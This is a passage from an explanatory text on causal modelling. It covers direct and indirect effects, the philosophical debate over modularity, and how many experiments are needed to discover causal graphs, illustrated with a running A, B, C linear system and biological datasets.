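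The usual real-world example, from 1976, concerns the contraceptive pill and thrombosis, or blood clots. The pill was suspected of causing thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which causes thrombosis too. If the two influences were equally strong, women on the pill would get thrombosis as often as other women. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, argues that the pill's direct effect is more useful for science than its total effect, because the total effect depends on how likely the women are to get pregnant without the pill. A trial among women with little chance of pregnancy would find more harm than one among women with a high chance of it, although the biology is the same.

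In *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, Zhang and Spirtes add a variable for a clotting chemical in the blood, which turns the pill's direct effect on thrombosis into an indirect one.

Many methods for learning graphs from data rule out exact cancellation by assuming faithfulness, which means that variables connected in the graph are also statistically dependent. When this assumption fails, these methods can infer the wrong graph. In the cancelling system, A and C are independent overall but dependent among cases with the same B, as we would expect if A and C were separate causes of B. A method that assumes faithfulness would therefore draw an arrow from C to B, when the true arrow runs from B to C.

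Two routes whose coefficients are unrelated will hardly ever cancel exactly by chance. But some mechanisms hold a variable steady by adapting to disturbances, and a null result is then no coincidence. Even partial cancellation can make an effect hard to detect. With a direct effect of −5.9, the total effect of A on C is 0.1. By the usual standards (5% significance and 80% power), an experiment comparing two settings of A one unit apart needs about 40 cases in each group to detect the original effect of 2, but about 16,000 to detect an effect of 0.1.

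If intervening on A doesn't change C, that is therefore good evidence that A has little or no total effect on C, but only weak evidence that no causal path connects them. Measuring B as well would help, because B would change with A even when C did not.

### Direct and indirect effects

The direct effect of A on C is the change in C when A changes and everything else in the model stays fixed. In the case from the table, holding B at 2.5 and raising A from 1 to 2 would lower C from 4 to 0, so the direct effect is −4.

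Holding B at the value it already has is still an intervention, even though it changes nothing at first. Before the intervention, raising A by 1 would have raised C by 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models shows that this leads to an odd result in logic. On the grill, the flame is at 3. If someone set it to 3, then turning the gas down to 2 would leave the meat well done. It does not follow that turning the gas down to 2 would leave the meat well done, because the flame drops with the gas unless someone has fixed it.

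The indirect effect is harder to isolate. Fixing B blocks the route through B, but the direct arrow has no variable on it to fix. In linear models, one can find the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total effect, which is how *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Mediation Models* (2026) defines the effect through a mediator, or intermediate variable. Here that gives 2 − (−4) = 6, which matches the product of the coefficients along the route through B. If several routes pass through the mediator, *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) adds up their products.

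Pearl offers another method, which also works for nonlinear models. Instead of fixing a variable, one gives a single equation an out-of-date input. Raise A from 1 to 2 and let B respond as usual, but leave A at 1 in the equation for C:

```
B = 2 × 2 + 0.5           = 4.5
C = 3 × 4.5 − 4 × 1 + 0.5 = 10
```

C rises from 4 to 10, so the indirect effect is 6. This calculation in effect switches off the arrow from A to C and leaves the other arrows in place. The same method can isolate any chosen set of routes in a larger graph.

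### When the effects do not add up

In the linear system, −4 and 6 add up to the total effect of 2. This stops being true once the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Suppose the equation for C has an extra term:

```
C = 3B − 4A + A × B
```

With all the noise terms at zero, C takes these values:

| | B = 0 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A = 1 | −4 | 4 |

Raising A from 0 to 1 raises B from 0 to 2, and C goes from 0 to 4. The total effect on C is therefore 4, but it can be divided between the direct route and the route through B in two ways. If A changes first, the direct route contributes −4 and the route through B contributes 8. If B changes first, the route through B contributes 6 and the direct route contributes −2. Both pairs add up to 4, and the equations give no reason to prefer either order.

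Pearl defines both effects relative to the starting point. The natural direct effect is the change in C when A rises but B keeps its earlier value, which is −4. The natural indirect effect is the change in C when A stays at 0 but B takes the value it would have had if A had risen, which is 6. These add up to 2, while the total effect is 4. The remaining 2 comes from the term A × B, which contributes only when both variables have changed. Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here, lowering A from 1 to 0 with B at 2 raises C by 2, so the total effect is 6 − 2 = 4.

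A statement such as "most of the effect runs through B" needs a definition of the effect through B. In one of Pearl's examples, a patient recovers only when given a certain drug, yet the drug's natural direct and indirect effects can both be zero. The patient takes aspirin only when treated with the drug, because the drug causes headaches, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient would not be taking aspirin without the drug. The natural indirect effect is also zero if aspirin does nothing for the disease by itself.

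The right quantity depends on the decision:

- To decide whether to offer the drug while patients go on using aspirin as they do now, one needs the total effect.
- To decide whether to recommend aspirin alongside the drug, one needs the direct effect at each fixed dose of aspirin, known as the controlled direct effect.
- A manufacturer that wants to remove the headaches needs the natural direct effect, because patients would then take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug.

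An experimenter can measure the first two by randomising the drug, or the drug and the aspirin together. The natural direct effect is harder to measure because patients must receive the drug along with the amount of aspirin they would have taken without it, and finding that amount requires leaving the same patients untreated. James Robins and Sander Greenland, who defined the same quantity in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect, pointed out that randomising two separate groups does not solve this problem.

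Pearl's solution is to assume that the noise terms are independent. The average natural direct effect is then a weighted average of the controlled direct effects, where the weights are how common each level of aspirin use is among untreated patients. This assumption relates a patient's aspirin use without the drug to the same patient's recovery with it, so a trial that observes each patient under only one treatment cannot check it directly.

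Some statisticians object to relying on natural direct effects. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that such an effect has empirical meaning only if someone can explain how to carry out the interventions it describes. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020), Robins, Richardson and Shpitser respond by looking for a treatment that could be tested. In the aspirin example, this would be a version of the drug without the ingredient that causes headaches. If the manufacturer can make one, and the ingredient affects recovery only by leading patients to take aspirin, an ordinary randomised trial of the new version would measure the effect Pearl defined.

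## Checking that one part can be changed without changing the rest

Every prediction in the A, B, C system has relied on modularity, the assumption that one can replace a structural equation without changing the form or parameters of the others. If setting B to 3.5 had also changed the 3 or the −4 in C = 3B − 4A + U_C, C would not have been 7. Philosophers disagree about how often real mechanisms allow such isolated changes, and anyone who experiments on one part of a mechanism has to check whether that mechanism does.

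### Modularity and autonomy

The philosopher Peter Menzies called a set of equations modular if one can intervene on any variable on the left of an equation without making the other equations false. Nancy Cartwright, in *Can Structural Equations Explain How Mechanisms Explain?*, points out that this combines two requirements. The first is that an intervention must leave the other equations intact, since otherwise it would not be a fair test of them. The second is that such an intervention must be possible for every variable that counts as a cause. Cartwright is the best-known critic of modularity, but she objects only to the second requirement.

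Modularity also distinguishes structural equations from equations that merely fit undisturbed data. Substituting B's equation into C's gives an equation that merely fits:

```
C = 2A + 3U_B + U_C
```

It correctly gives 4 in the undisturbed case, but it still gives 4 when someone sets B to 3.5 and C becomes 7.

Haavelmo made this distinction in the 1940s using the idea of autonomy, which he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. His example was a car on a flat, dry road. Speed tests would give an accurate equation relating the position of the accelerator pedal to the car's top speed, and a driver could rely on it. But any change in a working part could make the equation false, and it would not explain how the car works. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold in the altered car, so they have much more autonomy. Woodward brought the idea of autonomy into the philosophy of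 explanation, partly through examples from econometrics.

### Why Hausman and Woodward expect modularity

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1998 that people need the concept of a cause because they act as well as observe. Someone who only observes can rely on a regularity between barometer readings and storms, but someone who acts has to know what would happen if they changed the reading. Woodward adds that if causal claims are partly about what happens when we manipulate things, this readily explains why experiments can test them. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, replies that both arguments show only that modular systems are convenient for us, and that a good test for a causal claim need not be what makes the claim true.

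In *Causation*, Cartwright reports that Hausman also has an empirical reason. The complete cause of anything is very complex, so any two effects will probably have some causes they do not share. Two lamps may be on the same switch, but each has its own bulb, and someone can unscrew one bulb without affecting the other lamp. Cartwright thinks this is plausible for one-off events but doubts it for systems that repeat the same behaviour because of a single underlying structure.

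In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) also tried to connect manipulation with the causal Markov condition, a principle behind many methods for learning graphs from data. Under this condition, once we know the values of a variable's direct causes, only its descendants can give us further information about it. For example, once we know the air pressure, the barometer reading doesn't help us predict a storm.

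In outline, their argument starts with cases that all have the same pressure. The barometer reading still varies a little among them because of its noise term. If that variation comes from outside and affects the rest of the system only through the barometer, it resembles a series of small interventions on the barometer. Modularity implies that such interventions don't change the storm's equation, which doesn't contain the barometer. So the remaining variation in the reading should be unrelated to storms, as the condition requires.

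Cartwright's main counterexamples to the Markov condition are causes that work only some of the time and produce a by-product whenever they do. Suppose a chemical process succeeds on 80% of the days a factory runs it, and releases a pollutant only on the days it succeeds. Running the process is the only cause of both the product and the pollutant. The Markov condition would then require both to appear on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the days the process runs, but they appear together on 80%. If some unmeasured detail determines whether the process succeeds, adding that detail to the model as a common cause removes the problem. The counterexample therefore works only if the process's success is truly a matter of chance.

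In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward accepted that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument, reconstructed it, and questioned whether the causal Markov condition typically fails in cases with by-products. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they argued that violations of the condition would conflict with the common expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously. The *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) objects that their argument is invalid and that its conclusion is substantially weaker than the Markov condition. Restating modularity can make the argument valid, but perhaps without adding real insight.

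Without an agreed proof, it is safer to check the two assumptions separately. In the A, B, C system, the slope of 1.4 in undisturbed data depended on the noise terms being independent, and the slope of 3 under intervention depended on modularity.

### Replacing a law or using a separate cause

Cartwright distinguishes two ways in which a system can be modular. In the first, a second system is possible with the same laws, except that the law for one variable fixes it at a chosen value. This corresponds to a hard intervention. In the second, each variable has a cause of its own that can bring it to any value in its range, whatever values the other causes have. Changing this cause is a shift intervention, because the variable's usual equation still holds.

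In the A, B, C system, U_B can serve as the separate cause of B. Cartwright calls linear systems of this kind "epistemically convenient". Their separate causes must be able to vary, must not restrict one another's values and must be statistically independent. An experimenter who can randomise one of these causes can then easily measure the effects of the variable it acts on.

A system can be modular in one way without being modular in the other. Suppose a single cause completely determines two variables, X and Y, so neither equation has a noise term. Then nothing can change X alone while X's usual equation holds. But it may still be possible to cut the link between the common cause and X and set X directly.

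Cartwright also argues that experimenters can manage without separate causes. Suppose the only available way to raise B also raises C by 0.5 through another route. When B rises by 1, C rises by 3.5, and an experimenter who knows about the 0.5 can subtract it to get the true effect of 3. With a separate cause, the amount to subtract is zero, but the experimenter still has to know that. Dummy pills similarly balance the effect of patients' hopes instead of removing it.

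### The toaster

Cartwright's first example of a system without separate causes is a toaster. Heat makes a sensor expand until it touches a plate and completes a circuit. An electromagnet then pulls a catch, which releases a lever. The lever moves the toast rack and breaks a circuit. Because the rack is bolted to the lever, it has to move exactly as the lever does. Cartwright asks how any cause could affect only the rack.

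One answer is that the bolt is such a cause, since the lever would not move the rack without it. Cartwright has several objections:

- The bolt is part of what makes this machine obey these laws. It is not one of the events that follow one another while the toaster works.
- Among toasters that match the design, the bolt is always in place, so it does not vary. Among all the toasters that a factory makes, some bolts will be missing or loose, but these faults may not be independent of other faults.
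- A separate cause should be able to take the rack through its full range of positions, and the bolt may not be able to do that.

Disturbances do not work much better as separate causes. Hausman expects that something could usually disturb one effect without disturbing another. But disturbances often break the connection between cause and effect, whereas an experimenter needs something that adds to or subtracts from the cause's usual influence.

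This is a good argument against the claim that every effect has a separate cause, but a weaker one for the claim that nobody could replace the rack's law. An experimenter could remove the bolt and move the rack by hand. The lever would still move when the catch released it and would still break the circuit. Only the rack's equation would be gone, as in any hard intervention. Cartwright could reply that a toaster without the bolt is a different machine. The example does rule out changing the rack alone by gripping it while the bolt is in place, because that would stop the lever as well.

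She makes a similar point with a bomb sealed so that nobody can affect one step inside it without affecting all the others. If causation required modularity, either nobody could build this bomb or its steps would not really cause one another. She finds both conclusions implausible. The example is less of a problem for Woodward, who requires only that one can coherently describe an intervention, even if nobody could carry it out.

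### The carburettor and Pearl's reply

A carburettor mixes fuel and air for an engine. From a popular description of how one works, Cartwright constructed four equations for the fuel in its chamber:

```
Fuel in chamber = f(airflow; α) × pumped fuel + α′ × fuel from tube
Airflow         = g(air pressure; β)
Fuel from tube  = h(fuel in tube, air pressure; γ)
Air pressure    = j(suction of pistons, throttle; σ)
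```

The Greek letters are parameters, and all of them depend partly on the shape of the chamber. This is good engineering, because a separate part for each connection would waste space and material. But nobody can change one of these laws by redesigning the chamber without changing the others. For example, widening the narrow air passage to let more fuel into the engine would also reduce the drop in air pressure that sucks the fuel out of its nozzle, so the engine could end up with less fuel. Cartwright concludes that the carburettor is not modular.

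Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, replied that shutting down an equation does not require changing its parameters. Consider two falling objects whose accelerations both equal g, the acceleration due to gravity:

```
a1 = g
a2 = g
```

We cannot change g for only one of the objects, but we can catch the first object and hold it. Its equation becomes a1 = 0, while the second object continues to fall as before. Gravity still acts on the first object, but the hand exerts an equal and opposite force. Pearl proposes the same approach for the carburettor, where a flow regulator on the tube could fix how much fuel comes out without changing the shape of the chamber.

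Pearl adds that an equation in the model can be replaced even if no one has the technology to make the same change in the world. For example, no law or campaign can simply stop people smoking, but the effect of smoking on cancer is still well defined. Researchers can sometimes calculate that effect from experiments they can carry out.

This reply shows that shared parameters do not by themselves prevent an intervention on a variable. Cartwright's argument is about changing a law by redesigning the machine, but an intervention in the model requires only some way of overriding the law's usual result. The reply also explains why do(X = x) can be useful in a calculation even when nobody can carry it out in practice.

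Someone with a real tool still has to ask whether the tool does what the new equation describes. Pearl notes that Haavelmo represented fixing a variable by adding a term to its equation. To hold B at 3.5, the added term would have to be

```
s = 3.5 − 2A − U_B
```

This is 1 when A = 1 and U_B = 0.5, but it has to change whenever A or U_B does. A hand holding an object makes this adjustment automatically, because it pushes back exactly as hard as gravity pulls. A fixed dose of a drug doesn't adjust, so it is a shift intervention even if the experimenter describes it as setting a level.

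The tool can also change other equations. A flow regulator might obstruct the air and so change the pressure. Gallow, in *A Theory of Structural Determination*, gives a simple example with a bathroom scale, whose reading in pounds depends on the force in newtons that a person exerts on it:

```
Reading = 0.2248 × Force, rounded up
```

Someone could reduce the force to zero by putting a dead five-pound rat on the scale, so that the person refuses to step on. The scale would then read 5 instead of 0, because the rat adds 5 to the equation for the reading. Locking the bathroom door would also reduce the force to zero, but without changing that equation.

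In a passage that Pearl quotes, Cartwright objects that real policies are almost never as precise as the operation on the model, and often change many other things. Pearl answers that one can represent such a policy as several precise changes and calculate their combined effect. For this to work, the modeller must first find out what else the policy changes and include those changes.

### Changing variables and changing parameters

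Kuorikoski (2008), in *Varieties of Modularity for Causal and Constitutive Explanations*, answers critics of modularity by pointing out that a model represents a particular causal structure, never everything about a system. Models can also be modular in different respects, which determine what they can explain. A model is modular in variables if one can set each variable without disturbing the equations for the others, and modular in parameters if one can change each parameter without changing the rest.

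A small change to the A, B, C system shows the difference. Suppose the coefficients of A in the second equation and B in the third both depend on a physical dimension k, which is 2 in the original system:

```
A = U_A
B = k × A + U_B
C = (k + 1) × B − 4A + U_C
```

There are then two ways to raise B from 2.5 to 3.5 in the case with A = 1 and the other noise terms at 0.5:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
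| Undisturbed, k = 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| do(B = 3.5), k = 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 7 |
| k raised to 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 10.5 |

Holding B at 3.5 raises C by 3. Changing k raises C by 6.5, because it also strengthens the effect of B on C. The model is modular in variables but not in parameters, so an engineer can rely on the equation for C when controlling B but not when redesigning the link from A to B. In this sense, Pearl and Cartwright are both right about the carburettor, since a regulator changes a variable and a new chamber changes parameters.

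### Gene networks that reorganise

In some biological systems, setting a variable may change the other equations. In 2008 the philosopher Sandra Mitchell discussed experiments in which biologists disable, or "knock out", a gene to find out what it does. Sometimes the organism develops almost normally. The gene may have done nothing, or it may have had a spare copy. Mitchell suggested another possible explanation: the rest of the network reorganises when the gene is missing, so the remaining genes affect one another differently. Marcel Weber has raised a related problem for models of the circadian clock.

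Suppose that B is the activity of a gene, A is an earlier signal and C is a trait. Setting B to 0 in the usual case should reduce C from 4 to −3.5. But if the loss of B also changes the coefficient of A in C's equation from −4 to 3.5, then C stays at 3.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 4. An experimenter who compared only the values of C would conclude that B had no effect on it, even though C rises by 3 for each unit of B in the intact system.

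A defender of modularity can reply that if losing B changes how A acts, this change is an effect of B and belongs in the model. Adding variables for the genes that respond, with arrows from B, may make the equations modular again. This reply is reasonable, but the modeller has to discover the reorganisation before including it. The larger model may also be valid only for the loss studied, because removing a different gene could cause a different reorganisation.

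### Menzies and Cartwright on organisation

Menzies argued in 2012 that modular equations show how a mechanism is organised. To explain why an output depends on an input, one finds the variables on the paths between them and writes a modular equation for each step. Substituting the equations into one another then gives the relation between input and output. On this account, the equations identify what belongs to the mechanism and show how it produces the result. However, even a perfectly modular set of equations may leave out something about the mechanism.

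Cartwright answers with a comically elaborate pencil sharpener designed by the cartoonist Rube Goldberg. Flying a kite opens the door of a cage, which lets out moths, which eat a shirt. As the shirt gets lighter, a shoe drops onto a switch. After several more steps another cage lifts, and a woodpecker pecks the pencil to a point. Writing 1 for "happens" and 0 for "doesn't", the equations begin and end like this:

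```
Door open     = Kite flies
Moths escape  = Door open
Shirt eaten   = Moths escape
...
Pencil sharp  = Woodpecker pecks
```

These equations predict that holding the door shut will stop the pencil from getting sharp, and they show that on a day without wind one can lift the woodpecker's cage directly. But they leave out that the kite string runs under one pulley and over another before it reaches the door. If the kite flies and the door stays shut, the equations show which step has failed, but not that a pulley has split. Many other machines, with quite different parts, would satisfy the same equations.

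Cartwright therefore thinks a mechanism has two levels. The lower level is the arrangement of parts, and the upper level is the set of regular causal relations that the arrangement produces when it works. Structural equations describe the upper level well, but anyone who wants to repair the machine, improve it or build another needs to know about the arrangement.

She accepts that one can put everything into the equations. A modeller could multiply each cause by a variable that is 1 when the machine is intact and 0 when it is broken. A few machines have a separate part for each connection, so each part can have its own variable. The designers of a wartime radar project apparently wanted sets built this way because soldiers would have to repair them in remote places. Alternatively, one could define the first variable as "a kite flies whose string goes under a low pulley and over a high one",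 and define the others in the same way.

Both methods have drawbacks. It is easy to see whether a kite is flying, but much harder to check whether it is attached to a machine of exactly the right design. We also usually can't assign a probability to somebody building such a machine, so we can't treat its existence as an ordinary random variable. The definitions of the variables, rather than the equations, then contain most of the information about how the machine works.

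Cartwright considers the choice between one level and two a matter of convenience, but she thinks ignoring the arrangement leads to bad policy. Some government agencies publish lists of programmes that "work" because good trials found an effect in a few places. The same programme will work elsewhere only if the new place has the right underlying structure, just as flying a kite sharpens pencils only if the right machine connects the two. She admits there is no satisfactory general account of how arrangements give rise to equations. Her own account works for special cases, such as forces that combine by vector addition.

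In *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation*, Weinberger (2017) agrees with Menzies that intermediate variables contribute to explanations. But he argues that if a mechanism's components are just intermediate causes, no special kind of explanation connects one level to another. A modeller can accept this and still keep a drawing of the machine next to its equations.

### Testing which equations survive

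To test modularity, one has to know which relations an intervention should leave alone. Cartwright, in *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality*, gives a rule for hard interventions in linear systems without chance. One removes every law that has the target as its effect, along with every law that relates the target's causes to its effects through the target. The other laws should still hold. In the A, B, C system, with B held at various values from outside, the rule gives these predictions:

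| | Undisturbed | B held |
|---|---|---|
| Average of A | 0 | 0 |
| Change in B per unit of A | 2 | 0 |
| Change in C per unit of B, with A fixed | 3 | 3 |
| Change in C per unit of A, with B fixed | −4 | −4 |
| Change in C per unit of A, by all routes | 2 | −4 |

In the last row, the total effect of A on C changes from 2 to −4 because the route through B no longer operates. This is not a failure of modularity. If the total effect had stayed at 2, that would be a reason to suspect that the intervention had not held B fixed.

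Cartwright proves that, under certain assumptions, an equation states a true causal law exactly when it still holds under every such intervention on its right-hand variables. One assumption is that quantities are related only if causal laws make them so. This rules out cases such as two prices rising at the same rate for unrelated reasons.

If a relation that should have survived does change, there are several possible explanations:

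- The tool may be fat-handed. To check this, set B to the value it already has, which is 2.5 in the usual case. According to the model nothing else should change, so if C moves, the tool is probably affecting it by another route. A second tool that works differently is another good check.
- The graph may be wrong. If the average of A rises by 0.4 for each unit of B, that is what the rival model with an arrow from B to A predicts. If two unrelated tools give the same result, a side effect is less likely.
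- The equation may be missing a term. Suppose the effect of A on C is −4 when B is 0 and −2 when B is 2. The equation C = 3B − 4A + A × B fits both results without any change in its parameters. Testing a third value of B would help to show whether it is right.
- The mechanism may have reorganised. A change that appears some time after the intervention, or remains after B returns to normal, is a sign of this. The modeller then has to add variables for what changed or restrict the model to the period before it did.

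The experimenter also has to measure the relations themselves, because C can keep the same value even when its equation has changed. In the gene example, varying A while B was absent would reveal that A's coefficient had changed from −4 to 3.5, even though C was still 4. Small interventions are also worth trying before large ones, because a cell may not adjust its other genes when one gene's activity drops by a tenth, but may reorganise when that gene is missing.

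## Inferring the causal links from the effects of interventions

Anyone who knows the equations can calculate what an intervention will do. Experimenters usually have the reverse problem of working out, from the observed effects of their interventions, which variables affect which, and by how much.

One intervention is rarely enough to identify the causal links, even in a system without feedback loops. Suppose someone who has never seen the A, B, C equations randomises A and finds that B and C both respond. Both must be descendants of A, but five graphs fit that result. A could affect C only through B, affect B only through C, or affect both directly with no link between them. In the other two graphs, A affects both directly and one of them also affects the other. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004) point out in *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*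 that randomising a variable shows what it influences but not what it influences directly.

### From total effects to direct effects

Randomising each variable in turn gives enough information. Raising A by 1 raises B by 2 and C by 2. Raising B by 1 raises C by 3 and does not change A, and changing C affects neither of the others. So A can reach C only directly or through B. The route through B contributes 2 × 3 = 6, but the total effect is only 2, so the direct effect must account for the difference:

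```
Direct effect of A on C = 2 − 2 × 3 = −4
```

No variable lies between A and B or between B and C, so the measured effects, 2 and 3, are also the direct effects. Those are all the coefficients in the original equations.

With more variables there are too many routes to subtract by hand. Eberhardt, Hoyer and Scheines (2010), in *Combining Experiments to Discover Linear Cyclic Models with Latent Variables*, write the total effects as a matrix and invert it. In the A, B, C system, with one column per cause and one row per effect, this gives:

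```
Total effects            Inverse
      A   B   C                A   B   C
A     1   0   0          A     1   0   0
B     2   1   0          B    −2   1   0
C     2   3   1          C     4  −3   1
```

Reversing the signs of the entries below the diagonal of the inverse gives the direct effects 2, 3 and −4. With some rescaling, the method also works for linear systems with feedback loops.

This calculation assumes that each experiment acts only on its target and leaves the other equations unchanged (modularity). The −4 includes any effect that passes through unmeasured variables. The calculation also assumes that the equations are linear. If C's equation had an extra term A × B, the effect of B on C would depend on A, so the subtraction would no longer give a single direct effect.

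Randomising a variable cuts its connection with unmeasured common causes, so they do not matter here, but measurement error does. If the effect of A on B is measured as 2.2 instead of 2, the direct effect of A on C is calculated as 2 − 2.2 × 3 = −4.6 instead of −4. A direct effect that is really zero will almost never be calculated as exactly zero, so the investigator has to decide which small values to represent with an arrow.

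### How many experiments are enough

The most obvious way to find direct effects, varying one variable while holding all the others fixed, quickly becomes impractical. For ten genes with three levels of activity each, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines calculate that it could take 295,245 experiments. They prove that nine are enough if the investigator also uses the correlations among the non-randomised variables. In general, N − 1 experiments suffice for N variables when N is more than two. The proof assumes perfect data, no feedback, no unmeasured common causes, and faithfulness.

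There are 25 possible graphs without loops on three variables. Observation alone can sort them into 11 groups but can't distinguish the graphs within a group. The graph of the A, B, C system belongs to a group of six in which an arrow joins every pair of variables, so observation can't determine the direction of any arrow.

Suppose the investigator unluckily starts by randomising C. Neither A nor B responds, so C causes neither of them. The experiment cannot show whether A or B causes C, because randomising C removes their influence on it. But A and B are still correlated, and C cannot be the reason, so one of them must directly cause the other.

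The investigator then randomises B. C responds and A does not, which settles the remaining questions:

- A causes B, because there is an arrow between them and B does not cause A.
- B causes C directly, because it cannot reach C through A.
- A causes C directly, because the two are still correlated while B varies at random, and C does not cause A.

Two experiments have therefore found all three arrows. With luck, one experiment can be enough. For example, if A caused B and C separately and there were no other arrows, randomising A would show that both respond to it and that they are independent among cases with the same value of A. But no strategy that randomises one variable at a time can guarantee finding all the arrows among N variables in fewer than N − 1 experiments, even if it chooses each experiment based on earlier results.

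Randomising several variables at once, independently of one another, reduces the number much further. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, consider what an experiment shows about each pair. If it randomises one of the two variables, it shows whether that one affects the other. If it randomises neither, it shows whether there is an arrow between them. If it randomises both, it shows nothing about the pair. For eight variables, four experiments are enough:

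| Experiment | Variables randomised |
|---|---|
| 1 | V5, V6, V7, V8 |
| 2 | V3, V4, V7, V8 |
| 3 | V2, V4, V6, V8 |
| 4 | None |

For each pair of variables, at least one experiment randomises only one of the two. For V7 and V8, this is experiment 3. Experiment 4 then shows which pairs have an arrow between them. In general, N variables need log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, so a thousand variables need 10 experiments instead of 999, though three variables still need two.

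These results count only experiments, and each experiment may need many cells or patients. Checking for an arrow between two variables may require comparing cases that match on many other variables, and in a real dataset few cases will match. Unmeasured common causes also increase the number of experiments needed. The linear method of Eberhardt, Hoyer and Scheines allows for such causes, but it requires that, for every pair of variables, each is randomised in some experiment while the other is not. For eight variables, this takes six experiments that randomise four variables each. In their simulations of 100 random eight-variable systems, such experiments also gave more accurate results than experiments that randomised one variable each, with the same total number of measurements.

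### Faithfulness

The argument for three variables repeatedly treats a missing correlation as evidence of a missing causal connection. This step relies on faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the graph through the causal Markov condition, and that none arises because effects happen to cancel.

The assumption is false in the version of the A, B, C system where the direct effect of A on C is −6, so methods that rely on it reverse the arrow between B and C. Randomising B reveals the mistake, because C responds and would not if the wrong graph were correct, but randomising A does not, because B responds and C does not under either graph.

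Someone who randomised C and then B would find the correct graph, because randomising B blocks one of the two routes that cancel. The calculation from total effects also gives the right answer, 0 − 2 × 3 = −6. Cancellation is therefore mainly a problem for methods that use only the presence or absence of correlations. Measuring the size of every total effect avoids the problem but requires more experiments.

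Ni notes that guarantees for finite samples often require the relevant correlations to exceed some minimum. Effects that nearly cancel, as with a direct effect of −5.9, can therefore lead to the same wrong graph.

### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses modularity to search for causes. If no experiment intervenes on C directly, C's equation is the same in all of them. The direct causes of C should therefore predict it in the same way across experiments, while other sets of predictors often will not.

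The A, B, C system shows how this works. Suppose there are data from three settings: the undisturbed system, one in which something makes A vary more widely (with a variance of 4 instead of 1), and one in which someone randomises B. Regressions of C on different predictors give these coefficients:

| Predictors of C | Undisturbed | A varies more | B randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2 | 2 | −4 |
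| B alone | 1.4 | 1.1 | 3 |
| A and B | −4 and 3 | −4 and 3 | −4 and 3 |

Only the regression on both A and B stays the same throughout. The method tests every set of predictors this way, including the empty set, and also checks that the size of the prediction errors is stable. It then reports only the variables that appear in every set that passes.

This last step makes the method cautious. With data from only the first two settings, "A alone" and "A and B" both pass. They share only A, so the method reports A as a cause and leaves B undecided. Adding the third setting rules out "A alone", and the method then reports both A and B. With observational data from a single setting, it usually reports no causes.

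The caution also provides a statistical guarantee. If the tests accept the true set of direct causes with a probability of at least 95%, the probability of reporting any false cause is at most 5%. The guarantee does not require faithfulness, and the investigator does not need to know which variables the interventions acted on, provided that they did not act on the target itself.

Peters and colleagues give examples from yeast, in which other researchers had knocked out genes one at a time. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the knockout data than in undisturbed yeast, although none of the knockouts removed that gene. The difference was no longer significant once they took the activity of another gene, YPL273W, into account. YPL273W is therefore a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity, but other sets of genes might pass the same test.

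### Off-target interventions and unmeasured common causes

An intervention that also changes something other than its target can cause errors in the estimates for other arrows in the graph. With the earlier tool, which raises C by an extra 0.5 for each unit of B, the estimated direct effect of A on C is 2 − 2 × 3.5 = −5. This estimate is wrong even though nothing was wrong with the experiment on A.

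An unmeasured common cause can have the same result when an investigator uses a regression instead of an experiment. Suppose something unmeasured affects both B and C, so that their noise terms have a correlation of 0.5. If nobody can randomise B, the investigator may regress C on A and B. This gives coefficients of −5 for A and 3.5 for B, because a high B is now partly a sign of a high U_C. The off-target tool produced the same wrong values, so the investigator cannot tell from the coefficients alone which problem is present.

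Comparing settings can at least reveal that something is wrong. In the example with the unmeasured cause, randomising B changes the regression coefficients to −4 and 3. No set of predictors then passes in both settings, so invariant causal prediction reports no causes. The same usually happens when an off-target tool changes C directly, because C's equation then differs between settings.

### Protein signalling in single cells

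In 2005, the biologist Karen Sachs and colleagues tested causal inference on a signalling network that biologists already knew well. They studied 11 proteins and lipids that pass signals inside human immune cells called T cells. *Voting-based integration algorithm improves causal network learning from interventional and observational data* describes their nine experiments. Two were observational, and in the other seven the researchers used chemicals to activate or inhibit specific molecules. A flow cytometer measured all 11 molecules in each cell. The dataset that later researchers commonly use has 5,400 cells.

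A computer searched for the graphs that best explained the data, taking the interventions into account. The team kept the arrows that reached a confidence of 0.85, a threshold that *Identifying significant edges in graphical models of molecular networks* calls arbitrary. The resulting graph had 17 of the 110 possible arrows. Fifteen were well established in the literature, and at least one earlier study supported each of the other two. The search missed three known links.

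This was an impressive result, and the dataset became a standard test for new methods. But it is a less clean test than the score suggests. Eberhardt, Hoyer and Scheines found several problems when they examined the data:

- An inhibitor can make a molecule inactive without reducing the measured amount. The inhibitor for the protein Akt barely changed the measured level of Akt, so an analyst has to enter a low value by hand.
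- Inhibiting the protein Mek strongly affected another protein, Raf, although the published graph has no route from Mek to Raf. Feedback could explain this, as could adaptation or an inhibitor that hit more than Mek.
- The researchers applied the activating chemicals without the background stimulus that the other cells received. Differences from the observational cells could be due to either change.

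Other researchers have also found evidence that many of the interventions affected more than one molecule. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* lists two further points of dispute: possible unmeasured common causes, and disagreements between the accepted network and the data. A method that reproduces the accepted network may therefore reproduce some of its mistakes.

### CausalBench and large gene screens

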